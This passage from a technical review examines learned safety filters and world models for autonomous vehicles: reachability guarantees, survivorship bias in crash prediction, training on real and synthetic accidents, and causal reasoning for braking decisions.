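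The method adapts only to images that the world model saw in training, so it can switch between known hazards but can't add an unfamiliar one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues the related idea of specifying the constraint in words.

### Detecting danger while recovery is possible

A veto is useful only if the fallback action works from the state in which the filter triggers it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, studied this with a simulated vehicle that a language model steered past obstacles. At each step, the model received a text description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that learned a safety value and a recovery policy together from actual outcomes in the simulator. The experiment therefore tests the reachability method without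 a generative world model.

When ReGuard's recovery policy drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77% of trials and failed in 19%. A version with access to the true state of the simulation succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%. Without special training, general-purpose language models of the time did far worse, and the best, GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, succeeded in 40%.

Pandya and colleagues also built a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure immediately. Used alone, it stopped the simulation when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate of all, but only because a simulation can stop instantly and a moving vehicle can't. They then paired the monitor with a recovery policy that had succeeded in 82% of trials when it drove the whole way. The pairing hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor usually switched to the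 recovery policy when it was already too late to escape.

ReGuard also missed many unsafe actions. It classified states as recoverable or not almost exactly as the version with full information did, with an F1 score of 0.99 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But among the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, it flagged only 56% as unsafe. It had learned where escape was possible in principle and overestimated what its recovery policy could do. For a car, V should reflect what the installed fallback can do, which may be less than an ideal driver could.

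In a variant of the test, ReGuard could only give spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. The failure rate fell from 55% to 25% with an ordinary driver, but only from 68% to 57% with one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent.

### What the guarantee covers

The classical proof of safety starts from the fact that if V is positive now, at least one action leads to a state where V is still positive. The filter permits only such actions and replaces any other with a permitted one from the escape policy, so the margin never falls below zero. The proof holds only if the car starts in a state with positive V, the dynamics are correct, the failure set includes every real failure, and V is exact. The version for uncertain conditions also assumes the worst disturbance within a stated range, and its guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside that range.

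A latent safety filter learns its world model, failure classifier and V from data. Any of the three can be wrong, and the filter ensures safety only to the extent that they are accurate in the situation at hand. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only with respect to the training data, and that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances".

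In the braking example, an error in the dynamics can make the filter brake too late. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 19.3 m to stop. A filter that still assumes 7 m/s² calculates V as 1.2 m at a gap of 15 m, when the true value is −4.3 m. If it starts braking at that gap, which it calculates to be just safe, the car hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h.

Cao and Bansal produced a failure of this kind in simulation by adding a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. In the run they describe, three existing latent safety filters, including one designed to detect when its world model is uncertain, all let the car hit an obstacle.

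Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured how quickly safety declines as the assumed grip departs from the real grip. They learned V for a car from a hand-written model of its tyres, then simulated the car driving along a track. When the filter assumed the correct friction coefficient of 0.92, the car stayed on the track in all 30 trials. An error of 0.20 in either direction made it leave the track in at least 40% of trials, and an error of 0.30 in about 90%. On a more slippery surface, with a true coefficient of 0.72, assuming too little grip was safer than assuming too much, but it didn't restore the guarantee. Underestimating grip by 0.20 led to failure in 17% of trials, and overestimating it by the same amount led to failure in 73%.

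Sometimes the world model lacks the information on which safety depends. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm heat a pan of wax without letting the wax exceed 72°C. With an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it succeeded every time. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A spill was visible on camera once it happened, but for more than half of the movements that caused one, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. Black ice might resemble the wax, since a camera may not reveal the danger even when the car is on it. A pedestrian behind a parked van is more like the rice, since the camera can show the pedestrian only after they step out.

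A weaker, statistical guarantee is possible without a correct world model. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) set the filter's threshold using recorded hazardous actions held out from training. The probability that the filter accepts a new hazardous action then stays below a chosen level, δ. The proof requires the new hazardous actions to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A refusal is also safe only if the fallback keeps the system in states from which it can recover.

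The number of recorded hazards restricts how strict the miss-rate limit δ can be, because the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 of them. A 5% limit needs 19, a 0.1% limit needs 999, and a one-in-a-million limit needs about a million. The limit applies to a single action, not to a whole drive. If a filter misses 5% of hazardous actions and the planner proposes 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%.

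A strict limit can also produce many false alarms. If the encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent state, the filter can't block an action in the dangerous scene without also blocking it in the safe one. When Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs on a visual navigation task, the one with a separate encoder, trained only to distinguish safe from unsafe outcomes, refused the fewest safe actions at the same δ. Even a separate encoder can't recover information the sensors didn't record.

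### Evidence from vehicles

Most of the evidence for latent safety filters comes from robot arms and simple simulations. The simulated cars in Nakamura and colleagues' work and in AnySafe move at walking pace around a single obstacle in a square two or three metres wide, with no other traffic. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the approach to walking robots. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) is closer to driving and uses a realistic vehicle model, but it uses the safety value to penalise a steering policy during training, not to veto a finished planner's actions.

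Sahin and colleagues tested a reachability filter on a full-size electric car, on a dry, closed course. A professional driver tried to steer the car out of a corridor 6.8 m wide, at up to 75 km/h and close to the limit of the tyres' grip. The filter kept the car inside the corridor in every session, though it changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. The car also stayed inside in some runs where the filter used slightly wrong values for the grip, but these errors were all smaller than those that caused failures in simulation.

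This shows that a learned approximation of V can control a real car near its physical limits. But the car used precise satellite positioning and a hand-written tyre model with eight state variables, not a world model that interprets camera images. The course had no pedestrians or other traffic. The safety margin also ignored the car's width, so the car counted as inside the corridor as long as its centre of gravity was, even if a wheel had crossed the line.

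## Do world models foresee crashes that are about to happen?

All of these checks fail if the world model predicts a safe outcome for an action that would cause a crash. A ranking system then ranks the dangerous action highly, a veto doesn't trigger, and a safety value computed from the prediction is positive. World models trained on ordinary driving often make this error, even when the crash is half a second away.

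### Survivorship bias

Driving logs contain very few crashes. They do contain dangerous moments, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, but nearly all of these end safely because the driver brakes or the pedestrian steps back. A model trained on the logs can therefore learn that such scenes end safely without learning that the braking made them safe.

The gap matters when the planner proposes to keep driving towards the pedestrian. The logs contain almost no examples of that action in that scene, so the model has to extrapolate, and it tends to predict the ending most common in its training data. This tendency is survivorship bias, which some researchers call optimistic bias or optimism bias.

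Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, found the same error in world models for robots. They describe the prediction as a product of two factors:

P(future | scene, action) ∝ P₀(future | scene) × P₁(future | scene, action)

P₀ reflects how scenes like this one usually turn out, and P₁ reflects what the proposed action changes. If 99 in 100 such scenes ended safely in the training data, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a safe ending. An action that multiplies the odds of a crash by 20 changes them to 99 to 20, so the model still predicts a safe ending 83% of the time.

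Adding crashes to the training data raises the model's starting odds of a crash. If 41% of the training scenes ended in a crash, the model would predict a crash 93% of the time after the same action. But it would also predict a crash 41% of the time when the action was no evidence for or against one, so adding crashes can cause false alarms.

### One hundred recorded crashes

The most direct test of survivorship bias in driving comes from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 study by Zihao Sheng and colleagues. They took 100 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos filmed from vehicles. In each clip, the vehicle carrying the camera crashes. The world model generated a four-second video from the view at one moment and the path the vehicle actually took, without information about how other road users would move.

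The predictions started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 s before impact. With half a second left, the other road user has little time to prevent the crash, so a faithful model should show one almost every time.

They compared their own neutral world model with two earlier video models, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025). GEM can control the movement of other objects as well as the camera. It was trained on 4,000 hours of driving, first-person and drone footage, according to an article by Achisi (2025) of the Swiss university EPFL.

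| Share of videos showing a crash | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crash clips, from 0.5 s before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 routine clips from MM-AU | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 routine clips from nuScenes | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The difference on the crash clips is too large to be due to chance. With 100 clips, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 16% for Vista, 7% to 20% for GEM and 78% to 92% for the neutral world model.

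### How the crashes disappeared

Sheng and colleagues sorted the crash-free videos by what had prevented the crash. In some, the other road user slowed down or turned away. In others, that road user faded from the video. Sometimes the ego vehicle left the path it was supposed to follow, often by stopping early. Sometimes the gap stopped closing, because both vehicles moved at the same speed or because the video froze or broke down.

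The most common error for both Vista and GEM was the ego vehicle leaving its path. This and the error in which the gap never closed together accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In one clip, a van crosses the ego vehicle's path and the two collide. In Vista's version the van vanished, while in GEM's the ego vehicle stopped. In another clip, the ego vehicle runs into the back of a car. In Vista's version the car in front kept pace with the ego vehicle, and in GEM's it accelerated away.

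These errors need different remedies. If the ego vehicle stops early, the video shows the outcome of braking even though the planner proposed to continue. Software could detect that by comparing the vehicle's motion in the video with the proposed path. It couldn't detect a vanished van that way, because the ego vehicle would still be following the proposed path.

### Training on accidents

The neutral world model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general model that turns an image into a video. Sheng and colleagues trained it further on 7,700 clips from nuScenes, a standard collection of routine driving recordings, and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, 6,194 of which contained crashes. Because turns were scarce, they repeated clips with turns five times, after which crashes made up 41% of the training samples. Accident videos come without a record of the vehicle's motion, so they estimated its path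 from the images.

They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An ordinary loss counts every part of the picture equally. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall fills only 0.6% of a picture of 512 by 320 pixels, so erasing that pedestrian adds little to the total error. The new loss multiplies the error at each location by

1 + w

where w is zero outside the boxes drawn around road users and positive inside them. Errors on a pedestrian then count for more than errors on a patch of sky.

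To test the loss, the researchers gave another road user a new path, marked by moving boxes, in each of 158 nuScenes scenes. Some of these paths led into a conflict with the ego vehicle and others avoided one. The model placed the road user inside the boxes more accurately when trained with the weighted loss, and the gain was larger for pedestrians. In general, when the boxes moved sideways by a metre, a generated vehicle moved by about 0.96 m and a generated pedestrian by about 0.84 m.

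Such control is useful for building test scenes, but a safety check on the road can't use it in the same way because the pedestrian's path isn't known in advance. We also can't tell how much of the 86% came from the loss and how much from the accident videos, because the loss test measured how closely road users followed their boxes.

The crash test's timing may have made the test easier for the neutral world model. The models receive the ego vehicle's path as four positions, about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 s after the prediction starts. If the prediction starts 0.5 s before impact, all four positions come from after the crash, and an abrupt stop in the path can reveal it. The neutral world model had trained on thousands of crash clips with the same kind of input, so it could have learned to use this clue. Vista and GEM had little or no experience of crashes and may have treated the stop as ordinary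 braking, which would explain some of the videos in which the vehicle stops early.

A planner's proposed path contains no such clue, because it doesn't include the effects of a crash. Hiding the positions after impact would show how much the clue matters. The clue probably isn't the whole explanation, since the neutral world model also beat Vista in tests where the paths came from planners or showed a vehicle simply continuing.

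### False alarms on routine driving

The routine MM-AU clips test whether a model trained on so many accidents predicts crashes everywhere, or at least in any video that looks like MM-AU. These clips look like the crash clips but contain no crash. The neutral world model showed a crash in 8% of them, compared with 86% for real crashes, so it must be responding to more than the style of the footage.

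The false alarm rates are uncertain because the samples are small. The 8% rate is four clips out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. On nuScenes, one false alarm in 100 clips would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Even a rate of 1% per prediction could make a car that makes several predictions a second brake needlessly and often.

Near misses would be a harder test than routine clips, because two road users come just as close as in a crash but one of them brakes in time. A model that predicted a crash whenever two vehicles came close could do well on both crash and routine clips, yet make the vehicle brake for every near miss.

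All three models scored similarly on standard measures of video realism for routine driving, and the neutral world model was comparable to or better than the other two. These scores are therefore almost no help in judging whether a model will predict a crash.

### Half a second is too late

A car at 50 km/h needs about 1.5 s of warning to stop, so a prediction that starts 0.5 s before impact comes about a second too late. Even with no reaction delay, 0.5 s of warning is enough to stop only from about 25 km/h or less.

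The results that matter for a veto are therefore those from 1.5 and 2.0 s before impact. Sheng and colleagues plot them but give a number only for the 0.5 s start. They report that models predict more crashes when they start closer to impact, and that Vista and GEM do badly at all four starting points. The 86% is presumably the neutral world model's best result. Its recall (the share of real crashes it predicts) is probably lower when there is still time to brake.

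Lower recall 2.0 s before a crash wouldn't always be a mistake, because the other driver might still have braked and an accurate model should sometimes generate a video without a crash. Sheng and colleagues generated one video per clip, which isn't enough to distinguish a model that gives the crash a 60% chance from one that gives it 95%. Little of this uncertainty remains 0.5 s before the crash, so starting there is a good way to test for survivorship bias but a poor way to test whether a prediction could prevent the crash.

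Human viewers decided whether each video contained a crash, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. This reduces the risk of favouritism, although viewers can still disagree about a blurred contact in the last frames. A car would need software instead of human viewers to find the crash in the video, and the 86% doesn't account for that software's mistakes.

The choice of baselines also limits the comparison. Vista was about two years old and GEM about one at the time of the study, and neither was built to learn from accidents. The comparison shows that ordinary training leaves a severe bias, but not that the neutral world model is better than other models trained on failures.

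A much simpler baseline would also help. Vehicles half a second from a crash are usually already on a collision course, so assuming that each keeps its speed and heading should reveal many of the crashes. This method doesn't learn from past drives, so it has no survivorship bias. In Qu and colleagues' simulations of highway merging, a decision model's crash rate was 26.0% without predictions, 2.4% with predictions from their learned world model and 2.8% with predictions that assumed constant speed and heading. Their simulator supplied the positions of nearby vehicles, which a system using a dashcam would first have to estimate.

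### Choosing between two paths

Sheng and colleagues also tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They selected 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, proposed very different paths, one with a PDMS above 0.9 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) and the other below 0.2. Each planner proposed the better path in half of the scenes. The world model generated a video for each path, and the researchers used the scoring formula described earlier to choose between them.

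| How the path was chosen | Average PDMS |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.48–0.58 |
| Vista | 0.637 |
| Neutral world model | 0.783 |
| Always the better path | 0.959 |

Because of how the researchers selected the scenes, the better path averages 0.959 and the worse one scores between 0 and 0.2, so choosing at random would average between 0.48 and 0.58. By the same reasoning, the neutral world model picked the better path in about 77–82% of the scenes and Vista in about 58–66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

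The neutral world model still chose a failing path about one time in five, although one of the two options was always good. Some of those mistakes may come from the scoring formula, which penalises coming too close to another road user but not leaving the road, which NAVSIM also counts as a failure. Even a perfect video of the car driving onto a pavement could get a high score. The test also deliberately uses unusual scenes where planners disagree sharply, so the gain on ordinary driving would be smaller.

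### The pedestrian dummy

The final experiment used a real vehicle on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, in February and March 2026. A safety operator drove an electric van towards a crossing while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a wheeled cart. Two of the six trials were in snow, and in three the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle.

The researchers chose ten camera frames from each trial, five before the dummy began to cross and five after. For each frame, the world model compared two actions, carrying on and braking. The operator's action counted as correct, which was to carry on before the crossing and brake during it.

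Before the crossing, Vista selected the correct action in all 30 frames and the neutral world model in 27. During the crossing, Vista selected braking in only 30% of frames, while the neutral world model selected it in all of them. In Vista's videos, the dummy often stayed at the same distance even though the van was supposed to be driving towards it.

This optimism counts twice because the scoring formula rewards slowing down only if the rollout of carrying on contains a warning. When Vista fails to show the conflict, carrying on avoids the near-collision penalty and also earns credit for the distance covered. In the crossing scene where carrying on scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 on the neutral world model's videos, they scored 0.75 and 0.59 on Vista's.

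The neutral world model made all three of its errors in the last frame before the dummy began to cross, when the right choice was hardest to judge. Each time it braked too early, which is safer than braking too late, but this happened in three of the six trials.

The 30 frames during the crossing come from six approaches with the same van and dummy at the same site, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so they are not 30 independent tests. Six successes out of six would put the true success rate above only about 54%, with 95% confidence, compared with about 88% for 30 independent successes out of 30.

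The van also reached only 2–4 m/s (about 7–14 km/h) in the trials, and at 4 m/s it needs just 0.8 s of warning to stop. In the frames from the crossing, the operator had already released the accelerator and the van was slowing down. The model recognised a danger the operator had already responded to, which is easier than giving the first warning. The researchers ran the model on the recordings, so its choices did not control the van.

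Still, the neutral world model had not trained on any data from this van or site. Vista failed with the same images and scoring formula, so the difference in results came from the predicted videos.

### Synthesised crashes

Real accident videos are scarce and rarely include precise measurements. In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead edited recordings of safe drives so that they ended in failure. Their world model predicts which space around the car will be occupied over the next three seconds, using a three-dimensional grid with cells 0.4 m wide.

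The editing starts with a recorded scene and a target. The target can be a point just off the road, a solid object such as a wall, or the place where another road user will be if it keeps its present speed and direction. The method then bends the car's path towards the target. At step k of K, the new position is

(1 − γ) × inertial position + γ × intercept position, with γ = (k/K)²

The inertial position is where the car would be if it kept moving as before, and the intercept position lies on a straight course to the target. Over six half-second steps, γ is 0.25 halfway through and 1 at the end, so the car drifts off course gradually. Finally, the method recalculates the recorded surroundings as seen from the new path.

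This produces precise examples of where contact would occur, but nobody in them reacts. Other drivers follow their recorded paths, and the car passes through whatever it hits.

Yan and colleagues also changed the model itself. They added a penalty for predictions in which the car leaves the commanded path, the most common error of Vista and GEM. A second change gives more weight to the part of the scene that the path crosses, so that the model's predictions are less likely to leave out an obstacle there.

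The test used 450 edited clips. One measure is the volume shared by the predicted and true occupied space near the car's path, as a percentage of the total volume they cover, so a perfect match scores 100. The corrected model scored 45.9, while DOME and I²-World, two models trained only on safe drives, scored 14.2 and 21.4. On a similar measure for other road users' positions and shapes, the corrected model scored 25.1, compared with 8.8 for DOME and 14.2 for I²-World.

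These scores measure overlap, so a score of 45.9 doesn't mean the model predicted 46% of crashes. The same editing method produced both the test clips and the training failures, which gave the corrected model an advantage it wouldn't have on real accidents.

The supplement to the conference version, *AD-R1* (2026), tests different shares of synthetic failures in training. The overlap near the path was 38.1 with 10% failures and 45.9 with 20%. It rose only to 46.1 with 50%, and the prediction of the whole scene became less accurate. The 0% row repeats DOME's scores, but the corrected model builds on I²-World, so comparing 0% with 10% doesn't isolate the effect of adding failures.

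Yan and colleagues used their world model to train planners, not to veto actions in a moving car. The planner proposed paths, the world model predicted their outcomes, and training rewarded the paths with good predicted outcomes. The results are direct evidence that training on optimistic predictions can make a planner worse. The planner DiffusionDrive had a PDMS of 88.1 before this training. Training with the uncorrected I²-World lowered the score to 85.3, while training with a version that had learned from synthetic failures raised it to 89.1. The full method raised it to 89.8.

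Only a small part of that gain came from avoiding collisions. According to the supplement, the collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.6%, which is about 24 fewer collisions in NAVSIM's 12,000 test scenes. The planner improved more at staying on the road and making progress.

### Crashes from a simulator

A simulator can supply examples of a car crashing. For *ReSim* (2025), Yang, Chitta and colleagues collected 88,000 clips in the CARLA simulator, some from a competent driving program and others from one that chose its steering and speed at random. They trained a video model on these clips together with 85,000 from NAVSIM and 4 million from web videos. The simulated clips showed what happens after bad driving, and the real footage was meant to keep the generated video realistic.

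The model always received the car's path with the CARLA clips, because the earlier frames gave no sign that the car was about to swerve at random. For NAVSIM, the researchers hid the path half the time. They also used noisier training images than usual, because a model can restore a slightly noisy frame by averaging the frames around it, without learning how anything moves.

The researchers measured how far the generated motion departed from a human driver's path in 540 real Waymo scenes that were not in the model's training data. Lower scores are better, and real footage scored 0.58. Vista scored 1.89, ReSim without the CARLA clips 1.18, and the full ReSim 0.86. The simulated CARLA clips accounted for about a third of the full ReSim's improvement over Vista. Unsafe paths had no recorded outcome for comparison, so people judged the videos and preferred ReSim's both for realism and for how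 closely they followed the path.

To predict a crash, a world model must show the ego vehicle following the commanded path and keep other road users where they should be. A video in which the ego vehicle drives exactly as commanded but the pedestrian vanishes would still score well on the path measure.

Yang, Chitta and colleagues also trained a network to turn each video into a reward. It learned from CARLA's infraction scores, which penalise both collisions and very slow driving. Using this reward to choose among paths from several planners improved performance on NAVSIM by 25%, which suggests that what the network learned from simulated crashes carries over to real images. But a single score that mixes crashes with slowness is poorly suited to a veto, because a car that stops for a pedestrian may lose points for stopping.

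Qu and colleagues similarly included failures in the training data for their text-based model. At each decision during data collection, they simulated the outcome of every available action, including those the car didn't take. In half the episodes, they also forced the car into a few arbitrary manoeuvres so the data contained mistakes and recoveries. *SAFER* also trains on staged failures.

### Optimism in robot models

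Driving studies have compared only a few models. MiraBench, the robot benchmark from Yang, Shen and colleagues, covers 12 model configurations and shows that optimism varies widely among them. It takes a successful action, such as lifting an object, and changes it so that it should fail, for example by making the gripper hold too loosely or let go too early. It then measures how often the predicted video shows the failure.

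The scores ranged from 12.8% for the larger DreamDojo model to 87.2% for Wan 2.1. Some of this range comes from the test, because DreamDojo receives raw motor commands and must infer that the grip is too loose, while Wan 2.1 receives a written description of the faulty action. In a pilot study, the researchers also warned that Wan 2.1's videos were often too poor to show a recognisable success, which can make a model look less optimistic than it is. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. An automated judge did the marking and agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time.

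Larger models didn't reliably score higher. DreamDojo scored 48.7% with 2 billion parameters but only 12.8% with 14 billion. Success at ordinary tasks didn't indicate how well a model would show failures either. Kling 3.0 Omni completed every ordinary task in its videos but showed only 35.9% of the failures.

Extra training on successful demonstrations raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of failures it showed from 48.7% to 23.1%. If driving models behave the same way, fine-tuning one on more hours of good driving could improve its routine predictions but make it miss more crashes.

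## Does the imagined future show what the action itself would cause?

A world model can predict many crashes and still attribute them to the wrong actions. The check compares a rollout in which the car continues with one in which it brakes, and the comparison helps only if the two differ because of the action. Recorded driving is a poor source for learning what an action causes, because each recording contains only one action, and the driver usually had a reason for choosing it.

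### Three questions about braking

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb as a car approaches. A statistician might ask what usually follows when drivers brake in such scenes. A planner needs to know what would follow if this car braked now. After a collision, an investigator wants to know what would have happened in that episode if the driver had braked. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places these questions on separate rungs of a "ladder of causation": association, intervention and counterfactuals.

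The answers can be very different. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 drives past such a crossing, the pedestrian is about to step out. Drivers can often tell, perhaps from a turn of her head too slight for the car's camera to resolve. They brake in 90 of those 100 drives and in 45 of the other 900. If she steps out, the car hits her 5% of the time when the driver brakes and 50% of the time when the driver doesn't. If she stays put, there is no collision.

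| Chance of a crash | Brake | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Association: what usually follows in the logs | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Intervention: what would follow if this car did it now | 0.5% | 5% |
| Counterfactual: one recorded crash, after she stepped out | 5% | it happened |

In the logs, braking looks almost six times as dangerous as carrying on, although it cuts the risk tenfold. A veto based on the logged rates would therefore block braking, the safer action. The veto requires an estimate of the effect of an intervention, which is what would happen if the vehicle were made to brake. An accident inquiry requires a counterfactual estimate of what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently, because investigators already know that the pedestrian stepped out.

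World models learn from recordings to predict the future given the history and the action. For such a prediction to equal the effect of an intervention, the logged action must carry no information about the world beyond what the history contains (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*). The crossing breaks this condition because the driver saw something the camera missed. A sharper camera would remove the problem, since even in the logs, braking is the safer action among the drives in which she turned her head.

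### Replaying a recorded episode

Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with the investigator's question. They object to a common practice in which researchers take a recorded drive, give a world model the first part of it together with a different action, and call the resulting video a counterfactual. The papers that introduced Vista and Drive-WM both made claims of this kind. What the model computes in that case is

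p(Y | H, a′)

where Y is the video that follows, H is the history up to the moment of choice and a′ is the alternative action. The counterfactual is

p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺)

where Yₐ′ is the video that would have followed under a′, and F⁺ is the rest of the recording, which shows what really happened next. In the crossing example, H alone leaves a 10% chance that the pedestrian steps out, so a good model should show her doing so in about one video in ten. Once F⁺ has recorded her in the road, every video should show her there.

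Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. Abduction infers the state of the world from the whole recording, the action step replaces the real action with a′, and the prediction step runs the same world forward. Giving the model only H and a′ skips abduction.

Real driving recordings can't show what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. They built 186 cases in which another vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead, and ran each case three times. The first run is the factual recording. The second keeps the event but changes the ego vehicle's action, which provides the correct counterfactual for comparison. The third uses the changed action without the event. The models receive 1.5 s of history and predict the next second.

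Each predicted video gets a score for whether it looks more like the run with the event or the run without it. A score of 0 means it matches the run without the event, 1 means it matches the run with the event (the correct counterfactual), and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both.

| | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, history and action only | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| All cases, repaired | 0.70 | 0.67 |
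| Side-street cases, history and action only | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Side-street cases, repaired | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Without the later frames, both models tended to generate futures in which nothing happened. An investigator who used one of them to check whether braking would have prevented a side-street collision could get a video in which the other car never pulls out. Braking would seem to have prevented the collision, but a video in which the car doesn't brake might look just as safe.

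The repair needs no training. It estimates the depth of each pixel in F⁺, turns the pixels into points in space, and redraws them from where the camera would have been under a′. The world model then fills in whatever the recording never showed, such as the road behind a bus. Redrawing alone, with the model's original prediction left in the gaps, reached 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld. The recovered event therefore came almost entirely from the recording, and the world model's later filling-in mostly made the picture cleaner.

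The score also barely separates matching evidence from similar evidence. When Zhang and colleagues substituted evidence from a different case with a similar event, it scored 0.62 and 0.64, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for matching evidence in the same test. A separate measure of visual difference did detect the substitution. An inquiry would have to rely on that stricter measure because it needs evidence that shows the actual car in its actual position.

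There are other reasons to be cautious about using this to assign blame. The other vehicles follow a script and don't react to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slowing car keeps walking in the repaired video. The changes of action are also abrupt. In the 57 full-stop cases, the ego vehicle halts from one frame to the next, which no real car can do. The researchers also collected ten pedestrian crossings but left them out of the results because there were too few to analyse.

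Little of this is evidence against a live veto, because F⁺ doesn't exist yet when a car has to decide whether to brake. A model that shows the side-street car waiting may be making a reasonable forecast, provided it shows the car pulling out in a realistic share of its other videos. The average scores don't distinguish such a model from one that never shows the car at all, which would be the survivorship bias described earlier.

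### When braking predicts crashes

The misleading logs in the crossing example, however, matter a great deal to a live veto. *SAFER* describes how the problem can arise in a risk head, the small network that estimates the chance of a collision from a rollout. Hard braking and danger tend to occur together in driving data, so the head can learn to treat braking in a plan as a sign of a likely crash.

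Even when the model sees everything the driver saw, it may learn to use the brake command as a shortcut for predicting danger, because crashes are rare in the data and the command is an easy cue to pick up. In principle, the braking adds nothing in this case, since the scene already explains the danger.

SAFER's correction takes each recorded sequence of actions and makes a copy with harder braking. Acceleration commands run from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the copy subtracts a random amount between 0.1 and 0.5 from each of them, stopping at −1. The world model rolls out both versions from the same starting point. At each of the 16 steps, training then adds the penalty

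max(0, risk of the harder-braking copy − risk of the recorded actions)

If the head gives the recorded actions a risk of 0.30 and the copy a risk of 0.38, the penalty is 0.08. There is no penalty if the copy's risk is 0.30 or lower. The method is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing what would really have happened under harder braking.

The penalty can change only the risk head, because it is blocked from reaching the part of the model that predicts the future. Without that block, training could satisfy the penalty by making the recorded rollout look more dangerous. The block also means that the penalty can't repair a wrong rollout. The penalty corrects only the order of the two risks, so a head that gives both actions the same risk incurs no penalty, though it would be useless for choosing between them.

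*SAFER* addresses the problem earlier, when it collects its data. Some of its simulated drivers have random noise added to their steering and acceleration. In other episodes, a script makes an expert driver brake where it would have driven on, or keep the throttle open where it would have braked. The action then depends partly on chance, as in a randomised trial, so it is a weaker sign of danger. The random driver in ReSim, whose clips Yang and colleagues mixed with real footage, has the same advantage. Unlike the penalty, such data can also teach a model how much braking helps.

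But harder braking isn't always safer. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 40 m ahead and another car 6 m behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it stops after about 32 m and the car behind never comes closer than about 3 m. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the car behind hits it 1.4 s after it starts braking, with a closing speed of 25 km/h.

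Here the harder-braking copy is riskier, and the penalty pushes the head towards the wrong answer. Rear-end collisions in the training data counteract this, so the result depends on how many there are and whether the model's input shows the approaching car. In SAFER's CARLA version, the bird's-eye view extends only about 8 m back from the ego vehicle's position, so a car 6 m behind the bumper could fall outside it. The assumption can also fail at a junction, where braking may leave the car stopped in the path of crossing traffic.

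A designer could apply the penalty only when nothing is close behind the car and there is no crossing traffic. This would keep the benefit in ordinary pedestrian cases, but the car would need rear-facing sensors.

### Thirteen actions from one moment

A more direct way to learn what actions cause is to try several of them from the same starting point. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) does this for 606 decision points in the CARLA driving simulator. An expert program with access to the simulator's internal information first drives the whole route. The simulator then reruns the route 12 times. Each rerun overrides the expert for 2.5 s, starting just before it responded to a hazard, with a different action: accelerating straight ahead, braking, steering left or steering right, at three strengths each. Together with the expert's own choice, this gives 13 outcomes for each situation.

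Since the researchers assign the 12 alternatives, braking no longer signals that a driver has noticed something. Matching the situations is difficult because CARLA restarts each route from the beginning instead of restoring a saved moment, so traffic can end up in slightly different places. Khanzada and colleagues kept 606 of 2,467 groups of runs. They discarded most of the others because the groups were incomplete or the car hadn't carried out the intended controls exactly. They also trained classifiers to predict the action from records made before it began. The classifiers did no better than chance, which suggests that the starting conditions didn't reveal the action. Even so, they don't claim to measure exact causal effects.

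The study's best path predictor uses the car's recent motion, its past controls and the proposed action. Its average position error over 2.5 s was 2.2 m, compared with 4.9 m for a model that received only the action and 4.2 m for one that received only the history. Shuffling the actions at test time raised the best model's error by about 3 m, so its predictions depend on the action it receives.

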